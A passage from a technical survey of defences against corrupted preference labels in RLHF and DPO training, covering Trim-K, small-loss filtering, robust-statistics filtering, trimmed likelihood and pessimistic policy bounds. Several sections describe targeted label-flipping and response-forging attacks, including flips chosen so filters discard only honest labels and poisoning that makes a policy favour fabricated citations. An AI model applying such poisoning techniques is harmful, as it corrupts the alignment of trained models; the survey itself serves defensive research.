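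The same flips lowered the quality of every model. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers. With the flips, GAPO reached 27.8%, DR-DPO 27.4% and SimPO 25.1%. On the original labels, GAPO reached 35.7% and SimPO 32.1%. GAPO therefore led SimPO by more without the added flips than with them, which suggests that much of its gain is unrelated to label noise. Each GAPO step takes about twice as long as a SimPO step, but doubling SimPO's training raised its win rate only to 33.0%.

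GAPO has a clearer advantage when errors depend on the pair. Cho and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B by flipping labels to favour shorter responses. DR-DPO fell below plain DPO once the flip rate reached 20%, while GAPO declined gradually and stayed ahead of the other methods.

### Keeping the pairs with a small loss

Small-loss selection drops suspicious pairs altogether. It relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels, which gives wrong labels a high loss early in training. The R3M researchers tested a simple version in which they trained a DPO model on all the data, kept only the pairs with a learned reward difference above a threshold, and trained a second model on those. This doubles the computation needed for training. On summaries, the win rate rose from plain DPO's 57.7% to 62.6%, about the same as with R3M. On dialogues,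 it fell from 59.9% to 55.1%.

The filter can do harm because many high-loss labels are genuine. Suppose 1,000 pairs have a true gap of 3, another 1,000 have a gap of 0.5, and a tenth of the labels are flipped at random. Even if the first model has every gap exactly right, the 200 labels with the highest loss include about 105 flipped labels and 95 genuine ones. Removing them removes every label that favours the worse response on the pairs with a gap of 3, so the second model learns an infinite gap there. Any such filter would also miss about 42 of the 200 flips, because they changed a genuine label for the worse response into one for the better response.

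Real models have to estimate the gaps, so the filter is especially likely to discard correct labels on hard pairs. If the first model is wrong about a difficult subject, the labels that could correct it have a high loss, and the filter discards them before the second model is trained.

An attack can make the filter remove only honest labels. In the ten-topic dataset, the 96 chosen flips left four topics split 49 to 51. After fitting, the flipped labels in those topics have a loss of about 0.67, while the 162 honest minority labels in the six untouched topics have the highest loss, about 1.31. A filter that drops the tenth of the dataset with the highest loss therefore removes 100 of these honest labels and none of the 96 flips. A stricter filter next removes the labels for the careful answer in the attacked topics, which are also honest and have a loss of 0.71.

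Trimmed maximum likelihood repeats the selection during fitting, but this does not change this order if it starts from the attacked fit. An alternative is to let each label rule out fewer models. In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) use each label to remove the policies that contradict it, but do so conservatively, and report strong results in robot control with 30% corrupted labels.

### Trimming by possible damage

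Yang and colleagues propose Trim-K, a defence that removes the K pairs whose labels would shift the gradient most if flipped, whether or not those labels look wrong. In log-linear DPO, flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector of length s_i = β‖x_i‖. This length is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the label, so the developer can compute it for every pair and remove the K largest before training. K must be at least the number of flips that the attacker can make.

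Their main theorem bounds the distance between two gradients, that of Trim-K on the attacked data and that of plain DPO on the full clean data. Let S be the sum of the K largest scores and c the next largest score. For any set of at most K flips, the distance is at most

(Kc + S)/N + Kc/(N − K),

where N is the number of pairs. The first term covers the information lost with the removed pairs, and the second covers flips among the pairs that remain.

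Plain DPO has a simpler bound. K flips add K shift vectors to the sum of the gradients, so the average gradient moves by at most S/N. That is no larger than the first term of the Trim-K bound, so the closed-form guarantee for trimming is never better than the one for plain DPO. Yang and colleagues state that their results do not show which method is better.

A sharper form of the theorem replaces the first term with the actual change in the clean gradient when the K pairs are removed. This version can give Trim-K a lower bound than plain DPO if a few pairs have far longer feature differences than the rest. For example, with N = 1,000, K = 100, and scores of 2 for the top 100 pairs and 0.2 for the others, plain DPO's bound is 0.20 and the closed-form bound for Trim-K is 0.24. Near the start of training, however, every margin is close to zero, so each label's gradient is about half its maximum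 size. Removing the top pairs then changes the clean gradient by at most 0.11, and the sharper bound for Trim-K is about 0.13. If all the scores are equal, trimming cannot lower the bound, because the second term alone is larger than S/N.

Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but reduces the weight of the K highest-ranked ones. The pair with rank r gets weight exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ). With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the weights rise from 0.09 for the pair with the longest feature difference to almost 1 at the cutoff. The table gives results from the same Reddit experiment. "Penalty" means an added quadratic penalty on the distance between the policy's parameters and the reference parameters.

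| Method | Random flips | Longest feature differences | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trimming works best when the attacker flips the pairs with the longest feature differences. Trim-K then removes every flipped pair, and the remaining 0.018 is exactly what results from trimming the same pairs from clean data. But an attacker need not flip those pairs. The targeted attack placed only 42% of its flips among them, and trimming alone left the policy further from the clean one than no defence did. Trim-K also ranks pairs without using their labels, so an attacker who knows the features can predict which pairs it will remove and flip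 only others.

The penalty accounts for most of the improvement against the targeted attack, lowering the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming then lowers it by a further 9%. This further gain depends partly on which pairs are removed, because removing the same number at random gave a worse result in all ten trials. On clean data and under random flips, random removal was slightly better than removing the pairs with the longest feature differences.

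The defence is harder to justify against smaller attacks. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. With 20% or 30% of the labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty stayed closer to the clean policy than plain DPO did on all three datasets, though it was never far from DPO with the penalty alone. With 5% flipped, it was at least twice as far from the clean policy as plain DPO was. The penalty pulls the policy towards the reference whether or not there is an attack, and at 5% this pull did more harm than the flips.

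K is also hard to choose. In a test with a 20% attack, Yang and colleagues picked the K that brought the policy closest to the clean one on held-out pairs. In eight of nine runs of Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice was to remove nothing. With the penalty, it was usually the largest value tested, 32% of the data. A developer could not choose K this way, because doing so requires the clean policy.

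Flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount in a log-linear policy, but in a neural network the shift depends on the current parameters, so scores computed before training become outdated. Yang and colleagues tested a network with eight hidden units on top of fixed text features, again with 30% of the labels flipped. Trim-K with the penalty ended at a distance of 0.115 from the clean policy, compared with 0.141 for the penalty alone. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps reduced the distance for Trim-K with the penalty to 0.106. Without the penalty, Trim-K ended at 0.294 even with recomputed scores, further from the clean policy than undefended DPO at 0.213.

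## Robust statistics for reward models on fixed features

Trim-K ranks pairs by the length of their feature differences, but when features have many dimensions, an attacker can do a lot of damage with pairs whose differences are of ordinary length. Robust statistics offers a different test, for unusual patterns across the whole dataset. Statisticians developed it to estimate averages, and parts of it also apply to reward models whose features stay fixed during training.

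### Why many dimensions hide corruption

Suppose each clean feature vector has d = 100 entries, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Nearly all such vectors have a length close to √100 = 10. An attacker replaces a fraction α = 0.05 of the data with copies of a vector whose entries all equal 1. This vector also has length 10, so checking lengths won't reveal the attack, but the average of the dataset moves by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

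Checking one entry at a time does not help either, because a value of 1 is ordinary for a standard normal variable and the variance of each entry stays very close to 1. Taking the median of each entry, a common remedy for outliers in a single list of numbers, increases the error. Each median moves by only 0.066, but across 100 entries these errors form a vector of length 0.66.

The attack is obvious in one direction. Let v be the vector of length 1 that points the same way as the bad vectors, and project every vector onto v by taking its inner product with v. The clean projections have variance 1, and every bad projection equals 10. The variance of the whole dataset along v is therefore

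(1 − α) · 1 + α(1 − α) · 10² = 0.95 + 4.75 = 5.7.

In a direction chosen at random, the bad vectors typically have projections of about 1 in size, which hardly changes the variance. Classical estimators such as the Tukey median need a search over directions that takes far too long in high dimensions (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017, *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*). Excess variance is easier to find, because the direction of greatest variance is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is quick to compute. However, the dataset must be much larger than d, because chance alone raises the greatest variance to about 1.2 with 10,000 clean vectors and to about 2.25 with 400.

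### The filtering algorithm

Bad vectors cannot move the mean far without adding variance. If their average projection onto v is R, they move the mean by s = αR and add roughly αR² = s²/α to the variance. When no direction has much excess variance, the mean must therefore be close to the true one. The filter removes vectors until the data pass this test:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining vectors.
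2. Find the direction v with the greatest variance.
3. If that variance is at most 1 + Cα log(1/α), for a fixed constant C, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project the vectors onto v. Find a distance from the median beyond which there are clearly more vectors than a normal distribution predicts, remove those vectors and go back to step 1.

If 500 of 10,000 vectors are bad as above, a cut at a distance of 5 removes all the bad ones and almost certainly no clean ones. In less extreme cases the filter also removes clean vectors, but if each round removes more bad vectors than clean ones, it removes at most about αn clean vectors in total.

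A careful attacker can shift the mean by placing bad vectors among the clean ones. If α = 0.001, bad vectors with a projection of 3 move the mean by 0.003. About 0.135% of the clean vectors lie at least that far out on the same side, so a cut there would remove more clean vectors than bad ones. In general, the filter leaves an error of order α√log(1/α). For α = 0.05, this is about 0.09 times a constant, in any dimension. With only a length check, the average can be off by about α√d, which for the same α is 0.5 when d = 100 and 5 when d = 10,000.

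Diakonikolas and colleagues remove the logarithmic factor for normally distributed data by examining many directions at once. A clean vector can easily lie far out in one direction, but it is unlikely to do so in many perpendicular directions.

### What no estimator can avoid

No amount of data can reduce the error to zero. Take two normal distributions whose means are 0.132 apart. They overlap so much that an attacker with α = 0.05 can add bad vectors to either one and produce exactly the same mixture. The learner then cannot know which mean is right, and any answer is at least 0.066 away from one of them. For small α, this limit is about 1.25α in any dimension. The improved algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues achieves an error within a factor of about √2 of this limit.

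For clean data that are not normal but have similarly thin tails, α√log(1/α) is the best possible rate, even in one dimension. Such data may be lopsided, so a cluster of points in one tail could be genuine or planted.

The type of attacker matters here too. Diakonikolas and colleagues use "strong contamination" for an attacker who adds vectors after seeing the clean ones. An attacker who can replace vectors, as in the definition used for preference data, can also remove clean ones. For that case, they cite a proof that statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages, need a number of queries that grows faster than any polynomial to achieve an error rate better than α√log(1/α).

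### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Fitting a reward model robustly means protecting the average of the pairs' gradients from corruption. On clean data, this average is zero at θ_true, apart from sampling error. Corrupted pairs shift it, so the fit ends up at parameters other than θ_true.

Mandal and colleagues use trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameter θ and the set of (1 − α)n pairs that together make the labels most probable. Trying every set is impractical, so the algorithm alternates between two steps:

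1. Keep the (1 − α)n pairs whose labels are most probable under the current θ.
2. Refit θ to those pairs, with a limit on its length.

The algorithm starts from θ = 0, where every label has probability one half, so the first selection is arbitrary. It stops when a round improves the likelihood by less than α². No step can lower the trimmed likelihood, but the result may not be the best fit overall.

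The proof holds even if the selection discards clean pairs and keeps corrupted ones. At most αn corrupted pairs remain, so if every feature difference has length at most L, they shift the average gradient by at most αL. The discarded clean pairs are too few to change the clean pairs' average gradient much. The remaining clean pairs pull the fit back towards θ_true, more strongly the further away it is. This pull also depends on the coverage ξ and the slope of the logistic curve. The fit settles where the pull balances the shifts, at a distance from θ_true roughly proportional to α.

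Trimming can therefore make an estimate worse even when its guarantee holds. On the ten-topic dataset with no attack, trimming a tenth of the pairs evenly across topics raises the estimated gap from 0.99 to 1.46.

### Why forged responses call for a filter

An attacker who can only change labels is limited to the feature differences of clean pairs. Suppose these follow the 100-dimensional normal distribution from before. Each reversed label adds x or −x to the sum of the gradients, so the attacker can shift the sum furthest along v by reversing labels on the 5% of pairs with the largest projections onto v, which average 2.34 in absolute value. This moves the average gradient by at most 0.05 × 2.34 = 0.12. An attacker who can rewrite responses can give those pairs a projection of 10 each and move the average gradient by up to 0.5.

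The general version of this limit is called stability. Mandal and colleagues define a set of vectors as stable if removing any fraction α of them barely changes the set's mean or variance in any direction. For normal data, the allowed change is of order α√log(1/α) in the mean and α log(1/α) in the variance. Clean features are stable given enough data, but forged features may not be.

Trimming by likelihood does not restore stability, because a forged pair can have an ordinary loss and a very large influence. For example, if a forged pair has a margin of 0.5 and a feature difference of length 100, its label has probability 62% and its loss is 0.47, well below the 1.31 of an honest minority label at a gap of 1. Trimming therefore keeps the forged pair, even though its gradient has length 38, while a pair with a feature difference of length 1 has a gradient of length at most 1.

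The filter compares the variance in every direction with 1, but real features vary much more in some directions than in others, so the data needs whitening first. Whitening multiplies each x by Σ̂^(−1/2), where Σ̂ is an estimate of the clean covariance matrix, so that the clean variance is about 1 in every direction. The ordinary covariance of the corrupted data cannot be used as Σ̂, because in the earlier example it would scale the suspicious variance of 5.7 down to exactly 1 and the filter would detect nothing.

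Mandal and colleagues therefore start from a robust covariance estimate with a relative error of order α log(1/α). The theorem they use for this estimate assumes thin-tailed clean data and a sample size polynomial in d^t, where t is about log(1/α). With d = 100 and t = 4, d^t is 100 million. They also require ξ to be at least of order α log(1/α), since otherwise the clean variance in some direction is too small to estimate reliably.

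### One convex loss when only labels are false

Zhou and colleagues show that false labels alone require neither trimming nor a filter. Their estimator minimises a single convex loss, which is the ordinary logistic loss when the labels carry no privacy noise. Under uniform coverage, its error has a short derivation. Let Δ = θ̂ − θ_true, and let g be the average gradient at θ_true. The logistic curve has slope at least γ over the allowed range of gaps, and in a large enough sample the coverage is at least ξ/2. Since θ̂ minimises the loss,

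γ · (ξ/2) · ‖Δ‖² ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δ‖.

The αn false labels add at most α to ‖g‖, because every x has length at most 1. Dividing by ‖Δ‖ gives

‖θ̂ − θ_true‖ ≤ (2/(γξ)) · (α + chance error),

where the chance error is of order √(log(1/δ)/n). If the labels carry privacy noise, the usual factor 1/(1 − 2η) multiplies the chance error. It also multiplies α if the attacker acts after the noise enters the labels, but not if the attacker acts before.

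The bound is informative only for very small α. The feature differences have length at most 1, so ξ cannot exceed 1/d. With d = 100, B = 1 and the best possible coverage, the corruption term is about 1,000α. Two parameter vectors of length at most 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the bound rules nothing out unless α is below about 0.2%. An error within the bound can also reverse preferences. In the ten-topic dataset, where ξ = 0.1, the 96 flips that reversed four topics caused a parameter error of about 2.1, far below the bound.

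The factor 1/ξ reflects a real weakness, because an attacker whose share α reaches ξ may be able to falsify every label that carries information about some direction. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, give an example for linear regression that carries over to preferences. Suppose only a share α of the pairs vary in some direction, and the attacker replaces all their labels with coin tosses. The data then look the same whether the true gap on those pairs is B or −B. In one of the two cases, any estimate is off by at least B on those pairs, so the root-mean-square error over the dataset is at least √α · B.

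This square root also appears in a bound that Zhou and colleagues prove without assuming uniform coverage. They bound the error in the predicted reward gaps, rather than the distance between parameters, by a term of order √α/γ plus chance error. Chen and colleagues report that, in linear regression, an attacker who corrupts random data points but can rewrite their features is as powerful as one who chooses which responses to falsify.

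A single convex loss works here because a yes-or-no label has only two possible values, which limits how much an attacker can change it. Numerical ratings are harder to protect. In the linear regression problem that Chen and colleagues study, the attacker replaces the responses of a random share α of the data with any numbers. They prove that for any convex loss, the squared error can grow with the range of the true values. Their method alternates between least squares and reweighting the data under a limit on the covariance matrix. With enough data, its error depends on the noise in the honest responses and not on their range.

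### The missing curvature factor

The bound that Mandal and colleagues published in February 2024 contained no curvature factor. Zhou and colleagues (Appendix G) traced the omission to a reversed inequality in the proof. The pull towards θ_true depends on the slope of the logistic curve. The proof used 1/4 as the smallest slope, but 1/4 is the largest, reached only at a reward gap of zero. At a gap of 5 the slope is 0.0066, so the pull can be 38 times weaker than the proof assumed.

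The version of July 2026 uses a smaller slope, e^(−2L)/4, where L now bounds both the reward gaps and the lengths of the clean feature differences. It also adds whitening and filtering, which the 2024 algorithm lacked. The older proof had applied the length limit to corrupted pairs as well. The newer one applies it only to clean features and relies on stability to control the rest. Its parameter error is at most

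α · e^(2L) · (3/ξ + C·E) / (ξ/4 − α), where E = exp(√log(1/(2δα))).

The factor E grows slowly as α shrinks. With δ = 0.05, it is about 10 for α = 0.05 and about 21 for α = 0.001. The 2024 bound had 3 where the revision has 3/ξ, so the revision also worsens the dependence on coverage from 1/ξ to 1/ξ². The summary table of Mandal and colleagues omits the exponential factor, so the lemma is the better source for the rate.

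| Result | What the attacker may change | Method | Error due to corruption, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, 2024 | Labels and responses | Trimmed likelihood | (α/ξ)·E, with a faulty proof |
| Mandal and colleagues, 2026 | Labels and responses | Whitening, filtering, trimmed likelihood | e^(2L)·(α/ξ² + (α/ξ)·E) |
| Zhou and colleagues, uniform coverage | Labels | Logistic loss | α/(γξ) |
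| Zhou and colleagues, no uniform coverage | Labels | Logistic loss | √α/γ, in predicted reward gaps |

After the correction, a small enough α still ensures a small parameter error, but α must be much smaller than before. With ξ = 0.01 and L = 1, the 2026 bound falls below 2 only if α is less than about two in a million. Part of this strictness comes from loose steps in the proof. For gaps of up to 5, a curvature factor of about 150 would be enough, but the 2026 bound uses 4e^(2L), or about 88,000.

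Zhou and colleagues prove a better bound, but against a weaker attacker, so it does not show that the logistic loss is more robust than filtering. However, their argument extends to forged responses if the developer can discard every pair whose feature difference is longer than 1. Replacing αn pairs then changes the average gradient by at most 2α and lowers the coverage by at most α, so the error is still of order α/(γξ) when α is well below ξ. A length limit alone therefore gives a better proven bound than the 2026 algorithm. Filtering is needed when forged features have no such limit. It could also keep the error from growing with dimension when the clean features are well spread out, although the 2026 bound does not establish this.

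### Features learned from the same data

All these results treat the feature map φ as known and fixed. A developer can meet this condition by taking the features from a model that has not yet been trained on the preference data, freezing them, and fitting only the last layer. False labels can then change θ̂ but not x.

If training also updates the network that computes the features, a false label changes the features of honest pairs, even if the attacker never rewrites a response. This breaks the filter's assumption that a share 1 − α of the vectors come from a clean distribution.

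Measuring the coverage after training does not restore the guarantee. Suppose the network learns a feature that equals 1 on the corrupted 5% of pairs and 0 on all others. The second moment in that direction is 0.05, so ξ is at most α, and for B = 1 Zhou and colleagues' bound exceeds 10. Every label on the pairs where this feature is active is false, so the last layer has no correct labels from which to learn the feature's weight. A developer might notice the feature because it is active on so few pairs, but a feature for a legitimate topic that makes up 5% of the data would look the same.

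Learned features also undermine the bound on chance error, which assumes that the label noise is independent of the features. Learning the features on one half of the data and fitting the last layer on the other half restores this independence. The attacker can still influence the features, because a random half contains about the same share of corrupted pairs as the whole.

Frozen features from an earlier model are safer, as long as nobody corrupted that model's training data. But they may not capture something that annotators care about, such as whether a citation is real. The true reward is then no longer linear in the features, which violates an assumption of the theorems, and honest labels that depend on the missing quality can look like errors.

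## From a robust reward estimate to a robust policy

A reward model can have a small error on the dataset and still lead to a bad policy, because the policy may give responses that are rare in the dataset. Policy training favours such responses when the reward model overestimates their reward.

Suppose users ask one kind of question, which has three possible answers. The plain answer has features (0, 0), the corrected answer has (1, 0), and an embellished answer with invented citations has (0, 1). The true reward parameter is (1, −1), so the corrected answer is worth 1 more than the plain one and the embellished answer 1 less. In a very large dataset, 99% of the pairs compare the corrected answer with the plain one. The other 1% compare the embellished answer with the plain one, and an adversary with α = 0.01 makes all those labels favour the embellished answer.

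If each parameter is restricted to between −2 and 2, the fit returns (1, 2). This estimate is exact on 99% of the pairs, so the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gaps is only √(0.01 × 3²) = 0.3. But a policy that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward always gives the embellished one. Its suboptimality gap against a policy that always gives the corrected answer is 2.

### Three measures of coverage

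Guarantees for policies therefore depend on how well the data cover the responses that matter. Uniform coverage ξ is the strictest measure of this. In the example, the second-moment matrix of the feature differences has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal, so ξ = 0.01. Mandal and colleagues' theorem for uniform coverage requires ξ ≥ 5α, and 5α is 0.05 here, so the theorem does not apply. Real datasets often fail this condition too, since it requires data in every direction, even those no sensible policy would use.

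The relative condition number concerns a single comparison policy π†. Let Σ be the second-moment matrix of the feature differences in the data, and let Σ† be the same matrix for pairs with one response from π† and one from a reference policy. The relative condition number κ† is the largest value, over all directions w, of

wᵀΣ†w / wᵀΣw.

A value of 100 means that π† relies on some direction 100 times as heavily as the data represent it.

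The generalized coverage ratio ν also concerns one policy, but it uses the average feature vector m of that policy's responses. It is

mᵀS⁻²m,

where S is the second-moment matrix of the sum of the two responses' features in each pair. The inverse square makes this measure very sensitive to scarce directions. The table gives all three measures for two comparison policies in the example, with the plain answer as the reference. High values of ξ are good, and so are low values of κ† and ν.

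| Measure | Always the corrected answer | Always the embellished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage ξ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Relative condition number κ† | 1.01 | 100 |
| Generalized coverage ratio ν | 1.02 | 10,000 |

The data cover the corrected answer well even though uniform coverage fails. A learner may therefore do nearly as well as a policy that always gives the corrected answer, even if it never determines whether the embellished answer is good.

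### Choosing a policy by its worst case

Pessimism achieves this by judging each policy under the least favourable reward that the data still allow. Let Θ be a confidence set, meaning a set of parameters that contains the true one with high probability, and let J_θ(π) be the average reward of policy π if θ were true. The pessimistic policy maximises

min over θ in Θ of [J_θ(π) − J_θ(π_ref)].

The formula subtracts the reference policy's reward because labels provide information only about differences in reward. If all answers to a prompt share some feature, its weight can't be estimated from the pairs, and without the subtraction the worst case could be equally bad for every policy. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier bounds subtract an arbitrary vector instead, and that these bounds may not shrink as the data grow if the vector is poorly chosen. They recommend choosing a reference policy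 that makes κ† small.

Their confidence set contains every θ whose predicted reward gaps differ from those of the estimate by at most Γ, in root-mean-square terms over the data. Leaving aside a small regularisation term and the limits on the parameters, a policy's worst-case advantage over the reference is then

⟨θ̂, v⟩ − Γ · √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where v is the policy's average feature difference from the reference. In the example, Γ must be at least 0.3 for the set to contain the true reward. With Γ = 0.3, the corrected answer has a worst-case advantage of about 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The embellished answer has 2 − 3 = −1, because the data say ten times less about its direction. The pessimistic policy therefore gives the corrected answer.

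Mandal and colleagues build their set from the likelihood, because without uniform coverage a parameter can be far from the true one and still fit the data well. Their argument shows where coverage enters the bound:

1. The true reward lies in Θ, so the pessimistic policy's true advantage over the reference is at least its worst-case advantage, which is at least that of π†.
2. The suboptimality gap is therefore at most the amount by which some reward θ† in Θ undervalues π†.
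3. That amount is at most √κ† times the root-mean-square difference between the reward gaps that θ† and the true parameter predict on the data.
4. This difference is at most the curvature factor 1/γ times the corresponding difference in predicted preference probabilities.
5. The mean squared difference in probabilities is at most a constant times the slack, which is the loss in average log-likelihood that Θ allows.

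The slack must grow in proportion to α, or false labels could push the true reward out of the set. Because the slack controls a squared error, the gap is of order √(κ†α)/γ.

### Three algorithms for sequential decisions

Mandal and colleagues study tasks with H steps, in which both the reward of each step and the probabilities of the next state are linear in known features. A language model fits this framework with H = 1 if its whole response counts as one action. In longer tasks, the learner also has to estimate which states each action leads to, using trajectories that the adversary may have rewritten. The algorithms use a separate corruption-robust reinforcement learning routine for this. Given a reward function and the corrupted data, the routine returns a policy and an estimate of the best achievable reward, with an estimation error of at most f.

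Under uniform coverage, the algorithm fits the reward robustly, using filtering and trimmed likelihood, and calls the routine once. It needs no pessimism because the reward error is small in every direction. The data must cover both feature differences, because the reward depends on them, and the features themselves, because the next states depend on them. The gap is of order α^(1−o(1)), here meaning α times the slowly growing factor E from the parameter bound.

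When only the relative condition number is bounded, the algorithm keeps the set Θ of reward parameters θ whose average log-likelihood is within 6αH√d of the fitted parameter's, plus an allowance for chance. It then looks for the pessimistic policy, which has the largest worst-case advantage over the reference across Θ. Under the linear assumptions, the algorithm can swap the order of maximising over policies and minimising over rewards, so it can search for the reward in Θ that makes the best policy's advantage smallest. That advantage is a convex function of θ, so an iterative descent method can minimise it. Mandal and colleagues report a gap of order α^(1/4) for this method.

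The third algorithm reduces the order to √α by obtaining the downhill direction more accurately. It requires a bounded generalized coverage ratio as well as a bounded relative condition number.

At α = 0.01, α^(1/4) is about 0.32 and √α is 0.1. Comparing powers of α alone makes the result for uniform coverage look better than it is, because it leaves out the factor E, which is about 14 when δ = 0.05. The product αE is then 0.14, which is larger than √α, and it falls below √α only when α is less than about 0.36%.

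The likelihood slack can also make the pessimistic guarantee vacuous. With H = 1, d = 100 and α = 0.01, the slack is 0.6 before the allowance for chance. A model that assigns probability 1/2 to each response in every pair has an average loss of 0.69, so Θ contains this model unless the fitted model's loss is below 0.09. Even the true model has a loss of 0.58 at a reward gap of 1. If Θ contains a reward that is the same for all responses, no policy has a positive worst-case advantage over the reference policy, so the pessimistic objective does not favor any change from it.

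### Why the slope matters

The difference between α^(1/4) and √α comes from what the reinforcement learning routine returns. The search needs a subgradient (a generalization of the slope to functions with kinks) to go downhill. The routine in the second algorithm returns only a value, so the search must estimate the slope by moving θ a distance h in random directions and comparing the values.

Each value may be wrong by f, so the estimated slope may be wrong by 2f/h. If f = 0.1 and h = 0.01, two values that should be equal can give a slope of 20. A larger h reduces this error but blurs the function over a distance h, which adds an error of about h. The sum of h and f/h is smallest at h = √f, so the search ends with an error of order √f. Under a relative condition number, f is of order √α, so the final error is of order α^(1/4).

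Computing the subgradient directly avoids the division by h. For a fixed policy, the average reward is the inner product of θ and the policy's average features, so a subgradient of the best achievable reward is the average feature vector of the policy that achieves it. The first two algorithms use a routine from earlier work. For the third, Mandal and colleagues construct a new one that returns this vector along with the policy. This routine rewrites the decision problem as a linear program and solves it by gradient steps, using robust averages in place of ordinary ones. This reduces the search error from order √f to order f.

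Subgradients also reduce computation. The value-only method needs on the order of H^(3/2)d⁵/α³ calls to the routine, which is 10^16 for H = 1, d = 100 and α = 0.01, ignoring constants. With subgradients, the method needs on the order of 1/(αν) calls, or about 100 when ν is close to 1. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations, in a grid world with linear features.

The last step in the proofs of the α^(1/4) and √α gaps relies on an inequality that does not hold in general. Both algorithms average the reward parameters from the search and return the best policy for that average. The proofs use the inequality to conclude that this policy is nearly pessimistic. For a counterexample, suppose three answers each have one feature, with values 1, 0 and −1, the reference policy gives the answer with value 0, and Θ contains every θ from −1 to 1. The search ends at θ = 0, where all three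 answers are equally good. The algorithm may then return the answer with value 1, whose worst-case advantage is −1, while the reference answer's is 0.

A standard remedy for such problems is to return a random mixture of the policies found during the search. This would probably restore the √α gap for the subgradient version, but the published algorithms do not return a mixture. The result for uniform coverage does not use this step.

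### When only labels are false

The bounds of Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem, because they define their policy as the exact solution of the pessimistic objective. They also treat each response as a single action and let the adversary change only labels. No next states need estimating, so no routine adds an error f. Under a relative condition number, the part of the gap due to corruption is of order

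√(dκ†) · √α/γ.

Under uniform coverage, picking the response with the highest estimated reward is enough, and the corruption term is of order

α/(γξ).

Their √α improves on the α^(1/4) of Mandal and colleagues under the same kind of coverage, but they stress that they assume a weaker adversary.

Ignoring constants, the bound with the higher power of α, α/ξ, is lower than √(dκ†α) only when α is less than dκ†ξ². In the three-answer example, with the corrected answer as the comparison, this threshold is 0.02%. At α = 0.01, the two expressions are 1 and 0.14. Each must be multiplied by the curvature factor, which is about 5 when rewards are between −1 and 1. Even the smaller bound is then 0.7, compared with a difference of 1 between the rewards of the corrected and plain answers.

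Pessimism also explains why these guarantees need the data to cover only one policy. The learner avoids responses with little data, so errors in their estimated rewards do no harm. But it also avoids good responses that annotators rarely compared, and an adversary can keep the policy from using a good response by making its reward look uncertain.

### Agents with different preferences

Some systems contain several agents whose goals may differ, such as cars that share a road. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to n such agents. Each data point compares two joint trajectories and has n labels, one for each agent's preference. An adversary who corrupts a data point can change all n labels and both trajectories.

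Because n rewards give no single quantity to maximise, the goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The Nash gap measures the distance from this equilibrium by adding up how much each agent could gain from its best deviation.

Because each agent has its own reward, the learner fits one robust reward model per agent, and errors add up across agents. The learner also has to be pessimistic about what each agent gets from the proposed joint policy and optimistic about what that agent could get by deviating. Otherwise it might classify a policy as stable only because it had underestimated the gain from a deviation.

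The data must therefore cover more than the equilibrium. If two drivers keep to the right in every recorded trajectory, we cannot tell from the data whether one of them would gain by switching sides. Nika and colleagues assume unilateral coverage, meaning that the data represent an equilibrium and every policy that differs from it in one agent's behaviour. Earlier work on such games found this coverage both necessary and sufficient for a meaningful guarantee.

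The Nash gap is of order n·α^(1−o(1)) under uniform coverage and n√α under unilateral coverage, so the powers of α match those for a single agent. Under unilateral coverage, the learner searches the confidence set for the rewards that make the gap largest. It cannot compute the gradient of the gap at the unknown equilibrium, so it instead uses a robust estimate of the average feature difference between the two policies that generated the data. This substitute does not depend on the current reward estimate, so each step moves in the same direction until the search reaches the edge of the set.

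Both methods examine every joint policy, which is infeasible for all but the smallest games. Nika and colleagues therefore also consider coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, a shared random signal assigns each agent an action, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. The corruption term is again of order n√α. The running time includes a term (nd)^(log(1/α)), which is about 6 × 10^13 for n = 10 agents, d = 100 features and α = 0.01.

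### Which exponents could improve

Some loss proportional to α is unavoidable even with perfect coverage. At α = 0.01, an adversary who chooses which labels to change can turn a 51 to 49 split into an even one, which hides a reward gap of 0.04. A learner then cannot tell which response is better, so no method's loss can shrink faster than α. The linear dependence on α under uniform coverage is therefore the best possible, although the factors that multiply α might still be reduced. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that α/ξ is optimal.

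Under weaker coverage, the gap between the known lower and upper bounds leaves more room for improvement. In the coin-toss attack of Chen and colleagues, only a share α of the pairs vary in a certain direction, and the adversary hides whether that direction is worth B or −B. If π† uses the direction on a share q of the prompts, so that κ† = q/α, any policy loses at least qB/2, or κ†αB/2, in one of the two cases. This lower bound is linear in α, whereas the known upper bounds grow with √(κ†α). The two are close only when κ†α is near 1. For κ† = 1 and α = 0.01, the lower bound is 0.005B, while √(κ†α) is 0.1. Nika and colleagues say it is an open question whether √α is the best possible order without uniform coverage.

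Research on numerical rewards seems at first to settle the question. In *Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning method, the learner estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, prove that when an adversary replaces each reward with probability α, no method can guarantee an error below a constant times

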